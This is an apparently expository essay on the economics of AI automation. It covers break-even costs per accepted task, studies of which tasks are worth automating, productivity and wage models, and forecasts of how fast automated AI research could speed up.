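Suppose the set-up costs $500,000 and the system lasts 24 months before the firm has to rebuild it. (Both figures are invented.) At 1,000 tasks a month, the firm saves $18.50 × 1,000 × 24, or $444,000, and ends up $56,000 worse off. To break even it needs

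$500,000 ÷ ($18.50 × 24) = about 1,126 tasks a month

A manager who compared only the price of tokens with the cost of staff would expect to save $57.50 a task. At that rate, the firm would recover its $500,000 in under nine months, and even a firm with about 362 tasks a month would break even. The manager would therefore conclude that the firm should replace staff now, but a comparison based on the cost per accepted task shows that it should not do so at its present size.

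Small changes can reverse the second answer. If an hour of staff time costs $80 instead of $60, the saving rises to $25.50 a task and the firm comes out $112,000 ahead. But employers cut whole posts, and the freed time equals 2.2 people. If the firm can cut only two posts, it saves about $401,000 over the two years instead of $444,000.

Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, apply the same reasoning to security operations centres, the teams that investigate signs of computer break-ins. They spread the set-up cost over three years and express it as a share of what the staff would cost without AI. Adoption pays if the AI saves a larger share of staff costs than that. In the invented job, the set-up comes to 35% of staff costs and the saving to 31%, so adoption would not pay.

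Casoria and colleagues use the example of a centre that receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 208 need a person. When the AI is right, the analyst finishes in three quarters of the usual time. When it is wrong, the analyst still spends that much time, then does the whole task by hand. A model that is right 92% of the time cuts staff time by 17%, while one that is right 58% of the time adds 17%. After allowing for uncertainty, they find that a centre using the most accurate models, bought by the token, can justify spending only about 10% of staff costs on set-up. Their figures imply a staff bill of about $4,800 a day, so the limit is roughly $530,000 over three years.

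If analysts spent no time on the answers that the AI got right, the limit would rise to 80–90%. Tokens cost only about $110 a day, but renting five chips to run the most accurate self-hosted model costs $960 a day, more than the model saves in staff time. Full automation also removes the person who would have caught a mistake. Casoria and colleagues calculate that one missed breach every seven years, at the US average cost of $10.22 million, would cancel the gain.

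### Which vision tasks are worth automating

The rule can also give an estimate for a whole economy. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Earlier studies had mostly measured exposure, meaning whether AI might be able to do a task. Svanberg and colleagues asked whether an employer would save money by using AI for the task.

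Researchers searched a US government database of occupations and found 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that rely on looking at something, such as checking a tray for missing items. They surveyed people who knew the jobs about how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated the cost of building a system that accurate. Then they compared this cost, over five years, with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

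Engineering is a large part of the cost. Svanberg and colleagues assume $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, figures that come from one case study of a different kind of AI project. At their 5% discount rate, a firm has to be spending about $630,000 a year on a task to recover the engineering costs alone. In their example, a bakery falls short because its five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients, and automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. They call the size at which AI and people cost the same the minimum viable scale.

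"Beyond AI Exposure: Which Tasks are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?" finds that 36% of jobs include at least one vision task exposed to AI, but only 8% include one worth automating. About 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks are worth replacing. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The 23% share would rise to 30% if AI produced twice the value of a worker, and would still be only 49% if data and computing were free and the engineering team were small. It would reach 88% if one system could serve every firm in the country.

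*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, assumes firms can automate part of a task. It puts the share worth automating at 10.8% of exposed pay for firms acting alone, of which 2.4 points is full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. If the firms in an industry group used a common system, the share would be 96.7%. The two studies cover nearly the same tasks, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% is a reason not to treat either figure as precise. In both studies, the share worth automating depends mainly on how many users split the set-up cost.

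### From vision to language

Thousands of firms already share much of the cost of a language model, because they buy the same model by the token instead of each building one. Svanberg and colleagues add that language skills carry over between settings better than vision skills do, and that firms often have plenty of text for adapting a model. They still expect many firms to pay to teach a model about their own products and procedures.

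The next table puts their two engineering budgets, including two years of maintenance, into the invented job.

| Set-up and maintenance over 24 months | Break-even counting tokens only | Break-even at full cost per accepted task |
|---|---|---|
| Small engineering team, $410,680 | 298 tasks a month | 925 tasks a month |
| The invented set-up, $500,000 | 362 | 1,126 |
| Full engineering project, $2,250,680 | 1,631 | 5,069 |

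With the small team, the 1,000-task firm should switch. The price of the engineering project therefore matters more here than the price of tokens, since free tokens would add only $2.50 to the saving. Casoria and colleagues do not specify the set-up cost because it differs so much between companies. Reliable set-up costs for language models would improve these forecasts more than another benchmark would.

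In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the vision researchers predict that automation will come in two phases. Employers would first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, causing significant disruption. Automation would then slow until lower costs or new ways of sharing systems made the remaining tasks profitable to automate. If language models need less set-up than vision systems, their first phase should cover more work.

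### How the unit changes the date

The 1,000-task firm breaks even once it saves $20.83 a task. If only token prices changed, they would have to fall 15-fold, which would take about 13 months at Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year. A better model could get the firm there sooner, since the acceptance rate needs to rise only from 60% to 64%.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) estimate how fast such rates rise. They gave 41 language models more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work and asked people experienced in each job whether a manager would accept the result without edits. For the best models, the acceptance rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year between mid-2024 and late 2025. The table applies that pace to the invented job.

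| Basis of the forecast | Condition | When switching pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $2.50 an attempt against $60 | Now |
| Running copies | One copy can do the month's work in five days | Now |
| Accepted tasks plus set-up | 64% acceptance | In five or six months |
| The same, at a price that covers the seller's costs | 71% acceptance | In 13 to 16 months |

The last row uses $6.50 an attempt, the break-even price implied by OpenAI's 2025 accounts. The method gives no date for work like Epoch AI's own, where the models produced nothing that the staff would accept without changes.

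The third row is slightly pessimistic, because the AI would keep improving after installation. If acceptance rose by eight points a year and new models needed no new set-up, a firm that started today would make about $58,000 over two years. But it would make about $170,000 if it started the same two-year project a year later, so a firm with a profitable project may still have a reason to wait.

Forecasts also differ on whether the change will be sudden. METR's tests show success falling steeply as tasks get longer, which suggests that a job becomes automatable fairly abruptly when AI's time horizon passes the length of the job's tasks. Mertens and colleagues find a much flatter curve, with a task ten times as long only about seven percentage points less likely to succeed. In their data, the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but the success rate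 on any one task rises slowly. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which is also more useful to an employer because it can be used directly to calculate the cost per accepted task.

Extending their trend to 2030, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to complete most of these text tasks acceptably 88–97% of the time. They regard this as a fast scenario, and it leaves out the cost of deployment. Their prompts contained all the information the model needed, which an employer would have to supply. At success rates of 88–97%, using AI for the invented job breaks even at 512 to 590 tasks a month. A perfect model would lower this only to 490, because someone still spends 15 minutes checking each result. Firms with fewer tasks would have to wait for cheaper checking or set-up.

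For some work, running costs alone can be enough to forecast when employers will replace staff. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the sort of tasks that online platforms pay people to do in experiments. The two best models got 82.5% right for less than $0.25 a task, and a cheaper one got 78% right for $0.03. The paper calls the cost barrier to high-quality automation "already negligible". That claim is reasonable for short tasks with known answers, which need little set-up and almost no checking.

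In Svanberg and colleagues' model, the date when automation becomes worthwhile depends heavily on how fast the cost of a whole system falls. If the cost falls 50% a year, tasks that account for half of the pay for vision work become worth automating by 2026. If it falls 10% a year, the share is still below half in 2042. Epoch AI's price trend is a fall of about 92% a year, but it covers only the cost of running the AI model. A forecaster who applied it to the whole system would assume that engineers and data get cheaper at the same rate.

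### The $25 condition

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten things that had to happen, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. They gave the lowest probability, 16%, to the condition that running an AI equivalent to one person would cost less than $25 an hour.

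They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. If a chip delivering 10^15 useful FLOP per second cost $2.50 an hour, matching the brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. That price had to fall at least 100,000-fold. They expected better hardware to reduce it by a factor of no more than about 100, so the rest of the reduction had to come from AI that needed far less computation than a brain.

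On many tasks, AI already uses less computation than a human brain would. On Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5, an hour of software work takes at most 6 × 10^17 FLOP. A brain working at Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure would use 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, at least 600,000 times as much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that AI would need within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's computation, and GPT-5 falls below that range on this work.

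Costs have also fallen much faster than they expected. At 13-fold a year, costs fall 100,000-fold in about four and a half years. They had estimated that a dollar buys about 27% more computing power each year, so most of the fall must have come from better models and software.

The condition is still not clearly met, since it concerns an AI that can do almost any job. Even for one job, whether it is met depends on the unit. In the invented job, the tokens for an hour's work cost well under $25, but an accepted result costs $41.50. Ord's disputed estimates for GPT-5 fall above or below $25 an hour depending on the length of the task. The 16% now looks too low as a forecast of running costs. Cheap tokens help much less with some of the other conditions, such as capable robots, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 60%.

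### What employers have done so far

Surveys suggest that employers have mostly handed over pieces of work to AI, and have replaced fewer staff than one would expect from token prices alone. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), workers counted towards that share if they said AI had taken over at least one of ten tasks from a coworker or contractor. The most common task was analysing data, at 7.1% of workers, followed by reading work documents, at 5.7%. Ipsos (2026), which ran the poll in July, used a panel chosen by probability sampling, so the results should be more representative than those of an open online survey.

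The workers' accounts resemble the invented job in some ways. They used 66% of the AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, close to the 60% acceptance rate, but only 6% with no changes. They reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. The acceptance figure probably makes the AI look better than it is, because workers choose which tasks to give it.

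The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about a third of those who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. Savings that small rarely let an employer eliminate a job.

Freelancers are easier to replace than employees because their work usually comes as well-defined tasks and a client can just stop posting jobs. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, examined payments by businesses that use Ramp, an expense-management company. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*, the share of spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to AI providers rose from zero to nearly 3%. More than half of the businesses that used these marketplaces in 2022 had stopped.

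Among the heaviest spenders, $1 of AI replaced $33 of freelance work, according to Engineer's Codex's *Businesses Are Replacing Freelancers with AI at a 97% Cost Savings*. That is a cost ratio of 3%, close to the invented job's 4% counting only tokens. Like the token comparison, payment records leave out the time that a firm's own staff spend prompting the AI and checking its work. Across all the businesses, AI's share of spending grew by more than five times as much as the freelancers' share shrank, so most of the new AI spending must have paid for something other than replacing freelancers.

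Unemployment figures do not yet show large job losses among employees in the most exposed jobs. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* describes a 2026 study in which OpenAI placed 18% of US jobs, including data entry, bookkeeping and customer service, in its highest group for near-term automation risk. AI could in theory do 90% of the tasks in those jobs, but the workers used it for less than a quarter of that. Their unemployment had risen less than that of workers in the jobs OpenAI expects to change least. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring findings, but the break-even rule does predict a gap between what AI can do and what workers use it for when set-up is expensive.

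Unemployment is also a slow signal. Svanberg and colleagues note that US private employers eliminated an average of 11% of their jobs each year from 2017 to 2019, while total employment still grew. With that much turnover, a firm can shrink a department without dismissing anyone. If two of the six people in the invented job left within a year, the firm could hand their work to AI and leave the posts empty, and the lost posts would not appear in any count of layoffs.

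## Forecasting the effect on output and wages

When the firm in the invented job leaves two posts empty, two people are free to work elsewhere, and the economy can produce more with the same workforce. Forecasters estimate how much more in one of two ways. The task method multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the saving on each task. The worker method converts AI into human-equivalent workers and adds them to the labour force.

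### The task route

The task route uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics about how an improvement in one activity affects the whole economy:

gain in productivity = activity's share of output × cost saving on the activity

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Suppose work like the invented job makes up 5% of output. Based on token costs alone, AI saves 96% of the cost of that work, and productivity rises by 5% × 96%, or 4.8%. Based on the full cost per accepted task, AI saves 31%, and productivity rises by about 1.5%.

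The theorem is exact only for small improvements, so for a 96% saving the result depends on how buyers respond to the lower cost. The formula above assumes that they buy the same number of tasks as before. If they instead buy enough additional tasks to keep their spending on them the same, the gain is the share of output multiplied by the natural logarithm of (old cost ÷ new cost).

| What the cost includes | Cost per task | Gain if buyers want the same number of tasks | Gain if buyers spend the same amount |
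|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one attempt | $2.50 | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Everything needed for an accepted task | $41.50 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| The same plus set-up, at 5,000 tasks a month | $45.67 | 1.2% | 1.4% |

A forecaster who starts from the token price therefore predicts a gain three to nine times as large as one who starts from the accepted task. All the figures are based on the assumption that every employer adopts the AI and that the people it frees produce as much elsewhere. Firms with too little work to recover the set-up cost would not adopt it, so the 5% would shrink.

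### Acemoglu's estimate and Anthropic's

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem for an early, low estimate. The economist first circulated the paper in 2024, and it puts the gain in TFP at no more than 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu's article *Don’t Believe the AI Hype* gives the inputs. AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks and cut their labour costs by 27%, which reduces their total cost by 14.4%:

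4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

This is a cumulative figure, though it is easy to mistake for an annual one. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that the 0.71% in an early draft works out to only 0.07% a year.

The 27% saving is close to the 31% in the invented job, but it comes from studies of people using ChatGPT for simple writing and AI assistants for customer service. Acemoglu thought that even 0.66% might be too high, because AI learns such tasks easily, while other work depends more on context and has no clear measure of success to learn from. Allowing for this difference lowered the draft's estimate to below 0.55%.

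Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects to what the method leaves out. For example, productivity growth might double if more fields of science could advance by spending on computing. Acemoglu applies Hulten's theorem only to savings on existing tasks, so the 0.66% is a poor guide to AI's total effect even if its inputs are right.

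Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025) gives a much higher estimate. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and judge how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic weighted the savings by the time workers spend on each task and by each occupation's share of US wages. It counted no gain for tasks outside the sample and assumed that the whole economy would adopt the AI within ten years. On those assumptions, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP by about 1.1.

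The unit here is the time a person spends in the conversation, which leaves out checking and repairing the work afterwards. In the invented job, timing only the 15-minute check would give a saving of 75%. Including the time people spend redoing rejected work, the average task takes 39 minutes, a saving of 35%. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and notes that controlled trials have mostly found smaller savings, between 14% and 56%, and that one found a loss of time.

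Anthropic's estimate of the TFP gain over ten years is about 16 times Acemoglu's. If every task saved 80%, Anthropic's result would imply that AI affects roughly a tenth of all wages, more than twice Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks. The gain per task accounts for the remaining factor of about seven, which conflicts with the claim in *AI Economics* (2026) that it explains the whole gap. Part of that factor comes from Anthropic's use of the logarithm, which turns an 80% saving into a 161% gain.

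In January 2026 Anthropic revised the estimate to allow for failures and for tasks that AI does not speed up. The second correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily an economy can use more of one task in place of another. When it is below 1, tasks are complements, meaning that each depends on the others. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom.

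| Assumption | Extra growth in labour productivity, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Allowing for Claude's failures | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Tasks within a job are complements (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both corrections | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Tasks are easy to substitute (elasticity 1.5), failures ignored | 2.2 to 2.6 |

The 1.8 in the first row does not independently confirm the earlier result. Anthropic had a larger sample of a million conversations and had to decide how often a task must appear before it counts. It chose the threshold that reproduced the 1.8. If it had counted every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year.

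### Adding workers to the labour force

The worker route starts from a count of human-equivalent workers, such as Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million for OpenAI in 2025. In an economy with 100 million workers, 7 million more would increase the labour force by 7% if they could do any job. But AI workers can do only some tasks, and people still have to do the rest.

The table shows the difference in an invented economy of 100 million workers where AI can do 5% of the work. It uses an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and gives the increase in effective labour, which is the labour across all tasks, adjusted for shortages in some of them.

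| AI workers added | If AI could do any task | If the people it displaces move to other tasks | If they stay in their old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 7% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| 70 million | 70% | 10.4% | 4.9% |
| No limit | No limit | 10.8% | 5.3% |

Increasing the number of AI workers tenfold adds less than four percentage points in the third column. With 70 million AI workers, the increase grows from 10.4% to 21% if they can do 10% of work instead of 5%. Even large errors in the worker count therefore matter less as AI saturates the tasks it can do. Output would rise by only about two-thirds as much as effective labour until firms bought more equipment for the extra workers to use.

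Epoch AI's *GATE* model applies this approach to the world economy. For each task that AI can do, it counts "digital workers" and adds them to the people doing that task. Tasks are complements, so the tasks AI cannot do limit output. Economic growth leads to more investment in AI, which speeds up growth further.

With its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls such growth "far too aggressive to be plausible". According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, one reason for the result is that the model immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. That is about 400 times the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

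GATE also assumes that software can replace people in every task, although physical work would need robots. A single planner makes all the decisions, investing for everyone's benefit, and by default knows in advance how far automation will go. Epoch AI added optional settings that slow growth by assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure what AI will be able to do, or that workers cannot change jobs. Leaving out progress in other technologies makes the model's growth too slow rather than too fast.

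In the episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts of the podcast Empiricrafting were astonished by the 23% figure. The economist Ben Golub was more favourable in *GATE review* and expects the framework to have a real impact. GATE is more useful for showing which assumptions produce fast growth than for its default forecast.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. They ask what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity, at no cost and in any quantity:

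output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of output that the economy spends on those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software makes up about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. If AI did all the work that a person can do at a computer, which they put at a third of output, the gain would be about 18% with an elasticity of 0.3.

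That calculation holds the amount of all other work constant, as if the displaced workers did nothing. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the work done there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. So even with unlimited AI, the effect on output depends heavily on what displaced workers do next.

The history of computing supports the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though nobody is 100 million times more productive. A forecaster who had converted that computing power into workers would have greatly overestimated the growth in output.

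Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as machines take over more tasks, including research. In their first simulation, machines improve 3.6% a year faster than people, the rate they estimate for US business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, 9.5% a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

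The 3.6% depends on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If automation had proceeded at half the estimated rate, their lower bound for the gap between machines and people would fall to 0.1%. The results also depend on tasks remaining strong complements. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that disagreement over bottlenecks is the main reason economists and AI researchers expect such different growth.

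The choice between the two simulations depends largely on how quickly AI spreads to tasks it cannot yet do. A fall in the price of tasks it already does is not enough to decide between them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the large gains come after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### When chips have better uses

If chips are scarce, people may keep doing work that AI can do cheaply. Suppose an hour on one chip can either complete ten of the invented job's tasks or contribute $1,000 worth of drug research. Running the chip for that hour costs $5, or 50 cents a task, but using it for the tasks gives up $1,000 of research, or $100 a task. The economy is therefore better off if a person does each task for $60, even though running the AI costs less than a hundredth as much.

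This is comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. AI can be better and cheaper at both jobs and still do only one of them. An employer in a competitive market would not have to work this out, because drug companies would bid up the rent on chips until a task cost the employer about $100 in tokens. A forecast that extends today's falling token prices therefore assumes that the supply of chips will keep up with the valuable uses for them.

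The chip shortage protects workers only while it lasts. As companies build more chips, they run out of uses worth $1,000 an hour. Once the best remaining use is worth $200 an hour, each task costs $20 in computing, and a person can no longer charge $60 for it.

### Wages tied to compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, follows this process to its end. The economist imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all useful work with enough compute, in a world where compute keeps growing. The wage for work that both people and AI do then settles at

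wage = compute needed to replace the person × value of a unit of compute

If replacing an hour of someone's work takes a tenth of a chip-hour worth $200, the person earns $20.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy, food and logistics are possible bottlenecks, while the arts and hospitality may be supplementary. AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using chips to do it became worthwhile. People may continue to do some supplementary work without AI, but only at wages below the cost of having AI do it.

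Comparative advantage does not prevent this outcome. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country often makes both goods itself, and its costs set the price. In Restrepo's model, AI corresponds to the large country. Total output grows with the stock of compute, while the compute needed to replace all human workers stays fixed, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

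The same reasoning gives a wage for the invented job today. People check and redo the AI's work, so the hourly cost of staff, w, appears on both sides of the comparison:

$2.50 + 0.25w + 0.4w = w

The two options cost the same when an hour of staff time costs w = $7.14. If staff had no better work available, competition from AI could push that hourly cost down from $60 to about $7, ignoring set-up costs. If only token costs were counted, the limit would be $2.50. If the AI attempt became 13 times cheaper, the $7.14 would fall to 55 cents. In Restrepo's model, such falls eventually stop because the compute needed for each kind of work reaches a minimum and the value of compute levels off.

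People could still earn more in total than before AGI. Restrepo argues that any group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they would earn less by staying, the economy would gain if they left, which is impossible if it already uses its workers efficiently. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before.

This result is about total wages, so individual workers can still lose. If a shortage of compute delays automation, people move gradually out of the tasks AI takes over, and total wages rise throughout. If missing algorithms cause the delay, employers automate each task as soon as they can, and workers can suffer sudden losses. A group's pay drops in particular when AI takes over the last task that only its members could do.

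### Wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats AGI as a huge addition to the labour supply. In a competitive market, a worker earns the value of what one more worker adds. With technology A, labour L and capital K, the wage is proportional to

A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

where a and b are the shares of income that go to labour and capital. If a is 0.65 and b is 0.35, multiplying labour by ten while everything else stays the same cuts a $60 wage to about $27. Multiplying it by 100 cuts the wage to $12. If factories, roads and machines also multiply by the same factor, the wage goes back to $60.

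The supply of land is fixed, so adding labour and capital can lower wages. Suppose land earns 5% of income, labour 60% and capital 35%. Ten times as much labour and capital would then lower the wage by about 11%, to about $53, unless technology improved by 12% to make up for it. Barnett expects better technology to outweigh this effect for some time, perhaps many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stopped improving, adding AI workers would keep lowering wages until they barely covered the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

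Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The argument from physical limits is strong for the distant future but doesn't support the 20-year figure, which depends on whether AI workers multiply much faster than the equipment they need and whether their research raises productivity quickly enough to compensate.

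Barnett and Restrepo agree that comparative advantage guarantees people some work but not good pay. They differ over how scarce resources affect wages. Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall, but this assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land is scarce too, a zone without AI has to compete with the AI economy for it, and wages can fall. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that AI could also increase the supply of usable land and energy. Landowners could then gain while people who live only on wages lose.

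Low wages need not mean poverty in either account. Barnett points out that people could live on dividends, government payments or charity, and Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of compute. With most income going to chip owners, living standards would depend on who those owners were and how much governments redistributed.

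## Forecasting how fast AI research speeds up

In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, machines take over research as well as ordinary work. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so better models may arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Employers would then reach their break-even points sooner too. How much sooner depends on how many AI systems a company can run as researchers and how much those systems achieve together.

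### Why forecasters count copies

Takeoff forecasts mostly start from the number of running copies, because that number can rise much more suddenly than a human workforce can. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once a model can do a researcher's job, its developer only has to load the same files onto more chips to get more researchers. They expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

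Counting copies also reveals a feedback loop. If researchers halve the computation needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and those copies can look for the next improvement. Token prices matter little for this forecast, and finished tasks are hard to count because research has no customer who accepts or rejects each result.

### What progress depends on

A production function is a formula that relates what goes into an activity to what comes out. Cunningham and colleagues begin with one that the economist Charles Jones proposed for innovation in 1995. With compute for experiments added in the simplest way, it becomes

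growth rate of software efficiency ∝ L^λ × E^μ ÷ A^β

L is research labour and E is compute for experiments. A is software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same performance. A has risen quickly. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

The exponent λ is usually below one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then after efficiency has doubled, the same team improves it 16% more slowly, and the company needs 41% more researchers to keep up the old pace. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found that steady progress took more and more research effort.

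### The parallelization penalty

The 1,000 tasks in the invented job are separate, so 1,000 copies do 1,000 times as much as one. Research can rarely be divided this way. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced no more than one team would have. The table shows how much extra effort more researchers provide at different values of λ.

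| Exponent λ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 8 | 63 |

If the number of researchers grows 1,000-fold, a forecaster who assumes an exponent of 1 will therefore expect about 125 times as much progress as one who assumes 0.3. Nobody has a good estimate of the exponent for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think even the form of the function is unclear, because it depends on how AI systems differ from human researchers.

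### Why faster copies are worth more

A copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person can do as much work as 50 researchers, but in sequence, with each step building on the last. None of that work overlaps, so the penalty for overlap applies to the number of copies, not their speed.

This makes a large difference to AI 2027's forecast of a million copies at 50 times human speed. The table gives the copies' effort as a multiple of the human team's, assuming the company has 1,000 human researchers and each copy matches one of them in everything but speed.

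| Exponent λ | A million copies at human speed | 50 million people | A million copies at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 224 | 1,581 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 26 | 397 |

Counting the copies as "50 million people" hides their main advantage, which is speed. At an exponent of 0.3, they would achieve about 15 times as much as 50 million people thinking at normal speed.

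The same arithmetic helps a laboratory decide how to use its chips. In AI 2027's example, 1,000 specialised chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The slower setting has 440 times as many copies, which multiplies effort by 440^λ, while the faster one runs each copy 30 times as fast. The fast copies get more done if λ is below about 0.56. They do 1.4 times as much as the slow copies if λ is 0.5, and nearly five times as much if it is 0.3.

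Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. If a researcher spends five hours of a ten-hour project thinking and five waiting for experiments to run, thinking 50 times faster cuts the project to 5.1 hours. Research then goes about twice as fast, and thinking even faster adds almost nothing.

### The case for a fast takeoff

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to model these forces together. The model is "compute-centric" because the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the computation used to train it, adjusted for software efficiency. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up the design of chips and software, which increases the effective computation available for the next model. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his central estimate was about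 three years.

Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if the company got no more chips. Their answer depends on how fast software efficiency has grown compared with the number of researchers working on it. The computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard has halved about every eight months. The price of running models of equal performance has halved every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of that. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

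At that pace, efficiency doubles twice a year. If the number of researchers doubles once a year, each doubling of research effort brings two doublings of efficiency. Economists call this ratio the return to research. In the formula above, it equals λ ÷ β as long as progress is steady. If the number of researchers triples each year, the ratio is about 1.3.

On fixed chips, a ratio above one means the loop speeds up. Doubling the number of AI researchers would more than double efficiency, so the same chips could run more than twice as many copies. The ratio alone does not determine how fast this happens, because a lower λ slows every round. The next table assumes a ratio of 2, a 1,000-fold increase in researchers at the moment of automation, and no delays for experiments.

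| Exponent λ | First doubling of software efficiency | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 15 hours |
| 0.5 | 6 days | 30 days |
| 0.3 | 23 days | 5 months |

The assumption about experiments leaves out training time, which matters when the times are this short because training a new generation of models can take months. Eth and Davidson consider training time and the limited compute for experiments to be two serious obstacles. They reply that better algorithms would shorten training runs and reduce the compute that experiments need. They think the first systems able to automate AI research fully could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

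AI 2027 forecasts how much faster AI research would go in each quarter of 2027. In the first quarter, 300,000 AI copies that are better than any human programmer make progress four times as fast. The multiplier reaches 50 in the third quarter, when the copies are better than any human researcher, and 2,000 in the fourth, when they are superintelligent.

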